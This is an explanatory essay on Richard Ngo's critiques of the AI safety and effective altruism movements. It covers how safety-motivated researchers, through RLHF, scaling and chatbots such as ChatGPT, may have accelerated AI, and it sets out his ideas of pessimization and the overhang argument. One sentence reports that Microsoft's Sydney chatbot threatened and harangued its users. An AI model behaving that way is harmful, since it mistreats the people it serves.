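# Richard Ngo's critiques of the AI safety and effective altruism movements

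## Who Richard Ngo is and what he claims

Richard Ngo is an independent AI researcher and writer who worked first at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, two leading AI companies. For most of that time he studied the risks of very capable AI systems. He now argues that people who shared his concern about those risks did much to speed up AI development, through OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic, and that their movement has not faced up to this.

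### Career

Ngo grew up in New Zealand and Vietnam. While he was at school he began reading about AI online, partly on LessWrong, a forum where people argued about the dangers of machine intelligence long before the subject was respectable. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he had moved back and forth between philosophy and machine learning ever since. He took a joint degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford, then a master's in machine learning at Cambridge.

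Ngo joined DeepMind in London as a research engineer in 2018 and worked on its technical artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), he defined AGI as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, and conceded that the definition is loose because nobody really understands what general intelligence is. In 2019 he and two colleagues, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, trained characters in simulated worlds to follow instructions in ordinary language. One of their methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. Ngo says he got very little done, which he now attributes to alienation from the work.

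In 2020 Ngo left DeepMind, without an offer from OpenAI, and spent a year at Cambridge on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning. He wanted to know what people meant by AGI and what the arguments about existential risk were based on, because everyone at DeepMind had been more confused about this than he expected. By the time of the Filan interview he had written a long report on those arguments, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, and designed a course, AGI Safety Fundamentals.

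OpenAI hired Ngo in 2021 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, messaged him on Facebook looking for an in-house futurist. The two met fairly regularly. Ngo worked on the governance team, forecasting what advanced AI systems would be able to do and what risks they would bring. He doubts DeepMind would have given him as much freedom.

Ngo left OpenAI late in 2024. He says the main catalyst was the dissolution of the team led by Miles Brundage; he could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research. He has also named the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leadership as a significant factor, but says its safety policies were not one. He discourages people from describing his departure as a resignation on principle, and thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, when he had less money and prestige to fall back on. He has worked independently since leaving OpenAI, and in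 December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a book of science fiction stories.

### The movements and their plan

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, organisations and activists who try to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Many of its early arguments came from the rationalist community around LessWrong. Much of its money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, from distributing malaria nets to helping farm animals and protecting humanity's survival. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay by a critic of the movement, describes a similar history, in which the movement began with debates among academics and people on the internet, grew through the rationalists and effective altruists, and gained wide intellectual influence.

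Ngo's own life illustrates the overlap. He read LessWrong as a teenager, spent over a decade in EA and took jobs in AI safety. Institutions also connect the people in these communities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a parallel research world where young people can train, find funding and publish their work without going through academic machine learning.

People who say they care about extinction risk hold different views, and in comments on the EA Forum, Ngo separates them into several clusters. These include the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky; campaigners for a pause in AI development; academics; and people around Anthropic, who are more favorable to racing. He places himself in a loosely defined cluster concerned with social and political questions.

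Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Capabilities research makes systems able to do more, whatever their goals. Ngo often calls the research core of the movement "the alignment community". Its members disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough.

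The movement's plan, as Ngo summarises it, was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, which is usually called differential progress. The aim is to have methods for controlling an AGI ready before anybody builds one. By this standard, a project helps if it brings the necessary alignment methods forward by two years and AGI forward by one. It does harm if those numbers are reversed, even if it teaches people something about alignment. Judging a real project therefore requires estimating when the alignment methods and AGI would each have arrived without it. This is harder when the same work advances both. RLHF, for example, can make a model follow its user's wishes more closely, which also makes it a better product.

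Ngo says that differential progress does not seem to have guided MIRI much. In 2015, MIRI's Nate Soares described the institute's research as a search for what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. That description is about understanding and includes no estimate of impact. Ngo thinks differential progress began as a background consideration and became much more important as EA habits of thought spread through the field, because effective altruists tend to justify a line of research by its expected consequences. This history matters for his case because he can only accuse people of defeating their own goal if they held that goal.

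### The texts

Ngo has made his criticisms in pieces, over several years:

- 2023: remarks on proposals to pause AI development.
- 2024: a post on power-seeking in the AI safety movement.
- 2025: a talk on what he calls "third-wave" AI safety.
- 2026: a sequence of posts on LessWrong under the title "What just happened?".

He has also written short threads on "pessimization", his word for the tendency of a person or group to produce the opposite of their stated goal. Much of the 2026 sequence, the fullest statement of his critiques, relies on this idea.

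The sequence opens with "A retrospective of AI alignment". The second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), was online by 28 August 2026 and contains the detailed history of the three companies. Ngo promises more. The next post is to deal with the thought that "someone else will do it", and with his alternative, a programme of scientific research by people of high integrity. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, another writer's reply to the first post, quotes his plan for the last one, which is to discuss four current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes:

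- trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously
- doing alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research, above all building automated alignment researchers
- trusting Anthropic too much
- giving up clear thinking about politics for the sake of conformity

No third post appears to have followed by early December 2026, so parts of the argument exist only as announcements.

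### The central claim

Ngo begins the second post by saying that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning during that time. He writes that he is still not confident that accelerating AI was bad, because judging that would require large-scale reasoning about consequences that he cannot do reliably.

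Ngo is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

Ngo judges the movement by its own stated goal, which was for alignment to outpace capabilities. If his history is right, influential members brought about something close to the reverse, and some gained a great deal of power by doing so. That would be a reason to doubt their judgement or their candour whether or not the faster arrival of AI turns out well, so even someone who is glad that ChatGPT was launched could accept the whole argument.

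Ngo's claim still depends partly on counterfactuals. Saying that researchers produced the opposite of their goal implies that alignment would be in a better position relative to capabilities if they had acted differently. Whether that is true is a narrower question than whether the world is worse off, but it is still hard to answer. The word "tend" also commits Ngo to showing a pattern, since one project that backfires may be bad luck. This is presumably why he goes through the companies one at a time.

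Readers often still interpret Ngo as making the stronger claim of net harm. One sympathetic commenter on the second post compared taking a high-paying capabilities job to accepting a few million dollars to hasten human extinction. Another commenter thought that Ngo does not consider the consequences of capabilities progress clearly bad, and that his main point is that people did, on some level, what they had not meant to do.

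Some of the confusion comes from Ngo's own wording. He writes of "harmful and deceptive work" within the field, calls the launch of ChatGPT a colossal failure of coordination, and says that he is optimistic largely despite the efforts of mainstream alignment researchers. All of these remarks suggest that the movement did more harm than good, though he doesn't quite assert it in any of them. On the EA Forum he is more balanced, saying that a bunch of the movement's actions backfired and a bunch succeeded, and that what it learns from the experience may matter more than either.

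Ngo nonetheless concludes that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, then decide whom to work for, fund and associate with based on how sincerely people take part. He does not want a tribunal, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to run one. He still calls alignment a real and extremely important problem, and says he holds these researchers to account because they think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of their size.

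### The critic as insider

Ngo counts himself among those at fault. In the second post, he criticises Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, for never publicly criticising OpenAI while working there. He adds in a footnote that he and most of the other alignment researchers at the company did no better. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had strongly downvoted an old LessWrong post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he was afraid of the community alienating OpenAI, and he is horrified at "how sycophantic my past self was".

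He tells a similar story about Altman. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo took the argument as sincere. Then he heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power. He could not reconcile the two positions, and inferred that Altman had been lying about his motives. Hsu, who has known Altman for a long time, told Ngo that Altman had always seemed to him a pretty straight talker. Ngo answered that Altman has an earnest mode and a Machiavellian one, and is good at both.

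Ngo tells others to turn down money and prestige, which is awkward given his own career. A researcher from the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague pointed out in the comments that part of Ngo's audience, and part of the money that lets him work on what he likes, come from his years at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo agreed that he has a bunch of prestige and money from OpenAI, and said this should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. He doubts that his younger self could have learned the lesson without the money and without seeing prestigious institutions fail at close range. But he doesn't recommend the same route, because he thinks most alignment people at OpenAI became worse at dealing with such pressures.

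Ngo broke with EA slowly. In his forum comments, he recalls conceding for a long time that AI safety might have gone badly wrong by helping to bring about the AGI companies, without changing what he did. Watching the upheavals at OpenAI from inside changed that. He has since disengaged from EA and is sceptical even of its original spirit. He also describes himself as right-wing, "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense", which is unusual in these circles and influences some of his complaints about them. He advises people to discount his views somewhat, because he is drawn to big ideas and loses motivation when he feels pressure to be more careful.

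Ngo has more inside knowledge of some episodes than others. He was at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and at OpenAI from 2021. He was not at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT, and he has never worked at Anthropic. On these subjects he relies on published papers, what colleagues have told him, and two books by journalists, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, both of which he thinks are only partly right. He has withdrawn one accusation, that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale.

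Ngo's claims about motives are the most open to challenge. Rationalists usually take people at their word about why they act. Ngo says he partly set this norm aside for the second *What just happened?* post because it had worked out so badly, and tried instead to understand how fear and sycophancy had distorted people's thinking, including his own. He can report his own motives firsthand, but he is interpreting other people's, and some of them have given quite different reasons for what they did.

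## How safety researchers helped to speed up AI, in Ngo's account

Ngo's history of the three companies begins with RLHF, a training method that Paul Christiano started work on at OpenAI in 2017. By the end of 2022, researchers with safety motives had used it at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to turn language models into assistants that ordinary people could talk to. Published papers and the participants' recollections confirm much of this. People can more easily dispute how far RLHF sped up AI and who would have done the same work if these people had refused.

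### RLHF at OpenAI

A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. That gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to change this. The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

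1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a separate "reward model", which predicts the answer a rater would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

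Training by imitation alone would stop after the first step. RLHF adds the rankings and the reward, and much of the later argument is about how much difference they make. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the finished models, called InstructGPT, made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains that he expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of what an AI does. He wanted RLHF as a foundation for remedies such as iterated amplification, which uses AI assistants to help people with tasks too hard to judge alone. All the remedies involved learning from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers thought impractical, so he set out to show that it could work. He considered using artificial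 feedback for the first experiment, until his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced that this work should be done on language models, and his team finished its first RLHF project on them in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

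In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that this engineering became disconnected from the theory that justified it. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done little differently in the papers. He says the next stage more or less never happened. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check), and neither got very far.

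Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, thinks this is a bad way to judge research. If someone skips RLHF and starts with a more complicated method, nobody can tell whether the method's success comes from the added complexity or from the human ratings. This seems right as a point about science, though it doesn't explain why the simple method reached customers so much sooner than its successors. Christiano partly explains this in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had expected the successors to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He calls this a big miscalculation and concedes that researchers could have waited for somebody else to do RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models.

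### The case for bigger models

Amodei wanted larger models for a different reason. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he told her in 2019 that safety research needed a model strong enough for people to have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. In Ngo's account, Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Irving supported the scaling. He told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, that his team decided to make language models stronger after struggling to make them obey instructions.

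Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favored aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo records the correction in *What just happened?*. Ngo withdrew his charge about Amodei and the "scaling laws" paper after readers supplied new evidence. One pointed out that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred the charge because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. He has not withdrawn his claim that the paper did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible.

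In an exchange with critics, Christiano, whose work Ngo examines most closely, concedes that if safety-minded people did harm, they did it mainly by helping to train language models at all, and not through RLHF. The two kinds of work were never entirely separate, since by his own account the RLHF team had to build significant infrastructure for working with language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

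### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, worked mainly on reinforcement learning and pioneered the algorithm that InstructGPT later used in its final step. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, on the grounds that models that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers with alignment motives joined, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. One commenter on *What just happened?*, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, also remembers the honesty argument, and remembers telling everyone involved that it was obviously no good.

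ChatGPT followed in November 2022. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around then described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

Ngo's main evidence that RLHF mattered to the product is a comparison in the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues. OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using RLHF, and raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained without RLHF. In the same paper, raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

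These results suggest why people liked ChatGPT. For everyday requests from OpenAI's customers, training a model on human preferences pleased readers more than making it a hundred times larger. The training didn't make the model more capable in general, and scores on some standard tests fell until the team adjusted it. Only about 8% of the prompts in the ranking data were chat, the use ChatGPT was built for.

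Ngo uses the comparison against Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by imitation on good dialogues. But he misreads the paper. In a note inserted in his quotation, he says that the 175-billion-parameter model had supervised fine-tuning, when it was plain GPT-3. The figure he cites does include a fine-tuned model of that size, but as the baseline for measuring all the others. The famous result therefore does not compare imitation with RLHF. Another result in the paper does make that comparison, and there raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time. This still favors Ngo, but much less dramatically.

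Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, told Ngo that the result is probably overfitted, because OpenAI trained the model to please its raters and then asked raters to judge it. Ouyang and colleagues also tested raters who had produced none of the training data, and these preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only the tastes of particular individuals, but it could still have learned what paid contractors reward in a quick comparison, which may not be what customers want. Ngo first wrote that Barnes's point didn't change much, then conceded in the comments that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still finds it suspect that Christiano co-authored a paper with such a striking result and then left the result out when he assessed the effects of RLHF.

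### How much RLHF mattered

Christiano bases his defence on a different comparison, between two models OpenAI released before ChatGPT, one with supervised tuning and a successor with RLHF. He judged the difference between them to be modest. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with the public and made it easy to use, and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he makes what he calls a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

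Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano was willing to accept that figure once he understood that Habryka meant an increase of 2 to 5% in a very broad total. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

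Habryka later cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in early 2023 for threatening and haranguing its users, as an example of what happens without RLHF. Ngo repeats this as fact, but in the original discussion Habryka was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern about how Sydney had been trained.

RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably better, but nobody has separated its contribution to the success from those of the chat format and the easy access. This may not matter much for Ngo's argument, because if the format was what counted, it came from WebGPT, a project that had recruited alignment researchers by promising more honest models. Christiano's argument is a fairly good defence of his own work but a weak one of the community's.

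### DeepMind

When Ngo worked at DeepMind, the company paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2 and was betting on a different approach. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI believed that an intelligent system would need some sort of body, and a secretive team set up by co-founder Shane Legg trained agents in virtual worlds. One of these worlds, Gaia, was supposed to reproduce parts of evolution, with the agents hunting and eating each other. Legg had given talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind, and he had recently set up the technical safety team that Ngo joined.

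Irving changed this, according to Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. He arrived from OpenAI knowing that it had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he told his new colleagues that they had better improve. He also argued against Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who thought that language was of limited value without experience of the physical world. Irving thought that text already contains what people have learned from that experience.

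In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot fine-tuned with RLHF, which Ngo says was important for Gemini, the company's later flagship. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He said afterwards that the raw networks weren't very compelling to talk to and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". His testimony is useful because he has no stake in Christiano's reputation, but he too was comparing RLHF with raw networks, not imitation.

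People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Ngo thinks this argument was mostly a rationalisation, since the same people went on to add reinforcement learning. His evidence is weaker for DeepMind than for OpenAI, because he left DeepMind in 2020 and relies heavily on Mallaby's account of Irving's influence. Google was also training large language models outside DeepMind, so Irving can hardly be the only reason the company ended up with them.

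When Irving explained his move to the UK government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies improves safety but also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing this work anyway were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

### Anthropic

Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues wrote that researchers had once had a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, because there were no highly capable general AIs to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse.

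They then turned a language model into an assistant. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations in which an AI helps a person, and put all 4,600 words before the user's input. This was enough to make the model behave as an assistant, and the largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, lost little or none of their ability at tasks such as programming. The team also studied how to teach a model human preferences from less data, which would make RLHF cheaper.

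Ngo objects that nobody had such an assistant to align, so Anthropic invented one to have something to make helpful, honest and harmless. He finds it absurd to describe building the predecessor of Claude as tackling alignment directly. The paper supports his account of the order of events. But Askell and colleagues said they built the assistant because they expected to learn where alignment was hardest, and thought that persistent failure would be a persuasive argument for more caution in building larger models. Much of the assistant's ability was already in the language model, and the prompt made it usable, which may be worth as much commercially as creating the ability.

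Ngo also argues that "harmless" came to mean political control, because Anthropic's later papers included offensive or socially biased answers among their main examples of harm. The 2021 definition covers offence and discrimination, but it also requires the assistant to refuse to help build a bomb.

The three companies' work was connected. Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper adopted the criteria "helpful, honest, and harmless" from an Anthropic paper, and Amanda Askell co-wrote both. This makes it harder to treat any one company's work as proof that the same advances would have happened without the other two.

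### What would have happened otherwise

Hao and Mallaby independently concluded that safety arguments had backfired at the AI companies. Ben Landau-Taylor made a similar case in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* but put more weight on money and introductions. For example, Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by MIRI's predecessor, and the EA funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

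Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples. When he read about Christiano's decisions, he kept thinking that he would have done the same, and he says that if those decisions made things worse, he ought to change what he works on. But he thinks Ngo has considered only the harms. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for work that is hard to score, such as investigating how another AI has behaved. Marks suspects that the decision to build AI from language models contributed a good deal to all of this.

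Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of them to luck. Marks's defence of safety researchers is also awkward for them, because if they deserve credit for steering the industry towards language models, they are also responsible for the speed that came with them. If language models were coming anyway, the researchers deserve no credit for the shift and bear no responsibility for the speed.

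Several commenters on *What just happened?* think large language models were coming anyway. One says that Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, Nvidia and scattered academics would all have carried on, more slowly and with less focus. Another estimates that the movement sped up AI by two to four years at most. That commenter meant the estimate as a defence, but two years is a very long time for people who believe that alignment research is in a race with capabilities. Ngo rejects Hao's claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she underestimates how much the falling cost of computing would have contributed. So his dispute with these commenters is about how much sooner the models arrived.

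Ngo responds to the claim that someone else would have built ChatGPT by arguing that the most likely candidates were also alignment people. Irving's team had Sparrow. Anthropic, by Amodei's account, had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back, which Ngo credits. Habryka had made the same objection when Christiano named Schulman as someone who would obviously have used RLHF anyway. Habryka said Schulman had safety motives too, and might have listened if people had told him he was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Ngo's argument is strong for 2022 but gets weaker for later years, since a company the size of Google would not have ignored language models indefinitely.

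Other defenders say that anyone who blames the movement for the AI companies must also credit it with making the danger widely known. One commenter argues that without safety-minded people in charge of AI labs, no chief executive would be warning about extinction, and campaigners who met a senator would look like complete outsiders. Some critics of the movement agree that blame and credit should go together, but complain that its defenders take credit for the good effects of their work while insisting that the bad ones would have happened anyway.

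Commenters also disagree about what baseline to judge safety researchers against. One thinks alignment would be further ahead at today's level of AI capability if everyone in AI safety had refused to work on capabilities. Another replies that the fair comparison is with a world where these people never existed, and that by this measure they have helped alignment more than capabilities. Both could be right, because a group can do more good than harm and still do much worse than it might have.

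When Marks asked for a fuller account of the benefits, Ngo answered that this would mean evaluating counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can evaluate reliably. A commenter objected that the size of the harm matters if the harm is supposed to discredit the movement. Ngo replied that his main charge was about the amount of rationalising, and that he didn't feel able to show that the harm outweighed the benefits. He can show that people did a great deal of work under the name of alignment that made AI more useful and more profitable, but if the counterfactuals are as uncertain as he says, he can't show that alignment would be in a better state without that work.

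## Why Ngo thinks good intentions produced the opposite result

Ngo calls what happened pessimization, the opposite of optimization. In a comment on the first *What just happened?* post, he explained that the word describes a direction, so someone can pessimize without reaching the worst possible outcome, just as someone can optimize without reaching the best.

Ngo distinguishes harm that an enemy does on purpose from two ways people defeat themselves. In indirect pessimization, people create ideas or tools that help others do the opposite of what they wanted. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Ngo counts early AI safety as a case of this, because its advocates persuaded people that AGI mattered without giving them much to do about it, and some of those people founded AI companies. In perverse pessimization, a group sabotages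 its own goal, for example because its members' income and standing depend on the problem continuing.

### The causes Ngo proposes

Ngo puts much of the blame on marginal reasoning, which means judging an action by the small difference it makes while taking everyone else's behaviour as fixed. To judge a safety project this way, a researcher has to imagine history without it, and the project will look worthwhile compared with at least one of the many plausible versions. Someone who wants money, prestige or just to matter can settle on that version without lying. The aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities was already hard to check, and related aims, such as buying time for later work, left even more room for self-deception.

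In the second *What just happened?* post, Ngo compares such reasoning to timing a stock market bubble. An investor who believes the market is in a bubble may still buy, planning to sell just before it bursts. Most people should distrust that plan, because it depends on what other investors do, and many of them have the same plan. Each purchase also makes the bubble bigger.

One commenter thinks Ngo has this backwards, and that people prone to rationalising should rely more on standard methods such as textbook economics, because others can check the work. Another points out that people can bend moral rules too, by choosing whichever rule or reading suits them. A third answers that a community's existing rules are harder to bend, because evidence about consequences changes all the time and a self-serving change of mind can pass for a response to new evidence. Standard methods only help if people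 write their reasoning down, and Ngo complains that they often didn't.

Many people assumed that someone else would do the work if they didn't. If three groups could each build the same product, and each expects the other two to go ahead, each will conclude that its own decision hardly matters, even though the product exists only because all three reasoned this way. Ngo thinks something like this happened with the chatbots of 2022. He also thinks safety researchers underestimate their own influence. He claims that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can advance capabilities orders of magnitude more than equally clever mainstream researchers. He offers no measurement to support this claim, which flatters his readers.

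Ngo calls a more extreme version of the same mistake "jumping down the slippery slope." People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that it doesn't matter much if they contribute to it, and then play a major part in causing it. Karen Hao found this reasoning at OpenAI, where people took the arrival of AGI for granted and so felt they had to keep building stronger models to prepare for it.

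One commenter admits that people in AI safety, himself included, have done this too much, but asks how far they should go to avoid it. He doesn't think they should refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble, but he wants a principled place to draw the line. Another commenter suggests asking a five-year-old, who would say to tell the truth and not speed up something dangerous. That would rule out founding an AI company, but it is much less help to someone whose safety method also makes a model more useful.

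Ngo also blames deference to powerful people. He borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's distinction between saints, sycophants and schemers, and treats it as a spectrum from complete sincerity to complete scheming, with most people somewhere in between. These people flinch from criticising or contradicting powerful people, or even from feeling cynical about them, and then find arguments for not doing so. His main example is his own willingness to believe Altman.

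Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gives a similar account. He thinks people's beliefs usually shift until a well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, rather than people deciding to help kill everyone for money. Being intelligent, in his view, only helps them find better justifications. Another commenter suggests almost the reverse of Ngo's explanation. In this commenter's view, AI safety has no leader and the people at the top don't want the responsibility of being one, so junior researchers copy whatever the most respected person is working on, often without understanding why.

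Finally, Ngo blames the community's norms of charity. Rationalists tend to assume that people who are wrong have made an honest mistake. This is a good rule for a seminar, but it made publicly accusing somebody of rationalising or lying very hard, and doubters couldn't find out how many others shared their doubts. Ngo uses the term "pragmatic alignment" for the combination of this reluctance to accuse people and a readiness to accept arguments from consequences. People could justify almost anything by its effects on AI safety, with little risk of being accused of misusing the argument.

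Ngo finds the same gap in Christiano's test of integrity, which is to make each choice as though everyone will know what kind of person makes it. An employee might apply the test and decide that he doesn't mind people knowing he never criticises his employer. But the public doesn't know he has this policy, and may take his silence as a sign that the company is behaving well.

In his exchange with Sam Marks, Ngo combines these causes in a story about the First World War. A group foresees the war and sets out to prevent it. By 1905 its warnings about modern weapons have inspired several governments to set up research departments, where some of its leaders take jobs improving the aim of weapons. The impressive results attract enormous investment. Newcomers who want to prevent the war now work on targeting too, because each improvement spares some civilians. Eventually the group can't tell its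 sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying, so it can no longer act together. Marks himself had suggested comparing people in his position to a targeting engineer.

### The overhang argument

The overhang argument is Ngo's most detailed example. An overhang is unused potential that could allow a sudden jump in AI ability later. Suppose researchers stop improving their algorithms for several years while factories keep making chips. When the researchers start again, they can run every new idea on a huge stock of chips, and AI might go from harmless to dangerous within months. If they had never stopped, they would have reached the same level sooner but with fewer chips, and each further step would have taken longer.

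People who make this argument accept that faster progress now brings powerful AI closer. But they hope to gain more time with nearly dangerous systems, because they expect governments and alignment researchers to get much more done once such systems exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed overhangs in 2008, but only as background. Ngo says people later used them as a reason to hurry. Christiano, for instance, argued that low investment in language-model agents leaves "dry tinder" that would catch fire once the incentives grew. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He preferred a world where training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because slower growth in spending now would mean faster growth later.

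Ngo replies that early work usually makes more work possible later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would speed up its own development gradually, which suggests that early progress compounds. Early progress would slow later progress only if something else were scarce. But people used overhangs to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that some other input would hold AI back. Ngo calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limiting factor is always whatever safety people haven't yet decided to work on. Safety advocates in Washington have even worked on getting visas for AI researchers.

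The supply of chips was the best candidate for a lasting limit. Ngo thinks this limit is weakening too, because progress in AI has attracted so much money. He cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. He adds that Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by a former OpenAI safety researcher, has put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. A commenter objected that the fund's founder is not a typical safety person, because he openly wants America to race. Ngo answered that the founder was clearly part of the safety camp while at OpenAI, and had justified racing with the same kind of reasoning as everyone else.

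Ngo believes that the idea of a software-only singularity defeats the argument for speeding up AI to use up the hardware overhang. In this scenario, AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without any new hardware. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, but he says that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take it seriously. If they are right, a shortage of chips won't hold AI back, and everyone who sped up AI to use up the overhang was bringing the singularity closer.

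Several commenters think this misses the point, because everyone agreed that faster progress would bring the singularity sooner, and the hope was that it would then unfold more slowly. Software research needs computers for experiments, so even a software-only singularity should take longer with fewer chips. If it took six months with a given number of chips, it might take nine with half as many.

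That reply successfully defends the logic of the overhang argument but doesn't show that hurrying was wise. Gaining those three extra months might mean losing several years of preparation beforehand. Chips also may not be scarce when it matters, because impressive AI attracts investment in hardware. One commenter who accepts the reply still thinks the timing was close to the worst possible, because he expects AI to start improving itself just as the supply of chips is growing fastest. Another, who had found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now doubts that a four-year delay to language models would have made later progress much faster.

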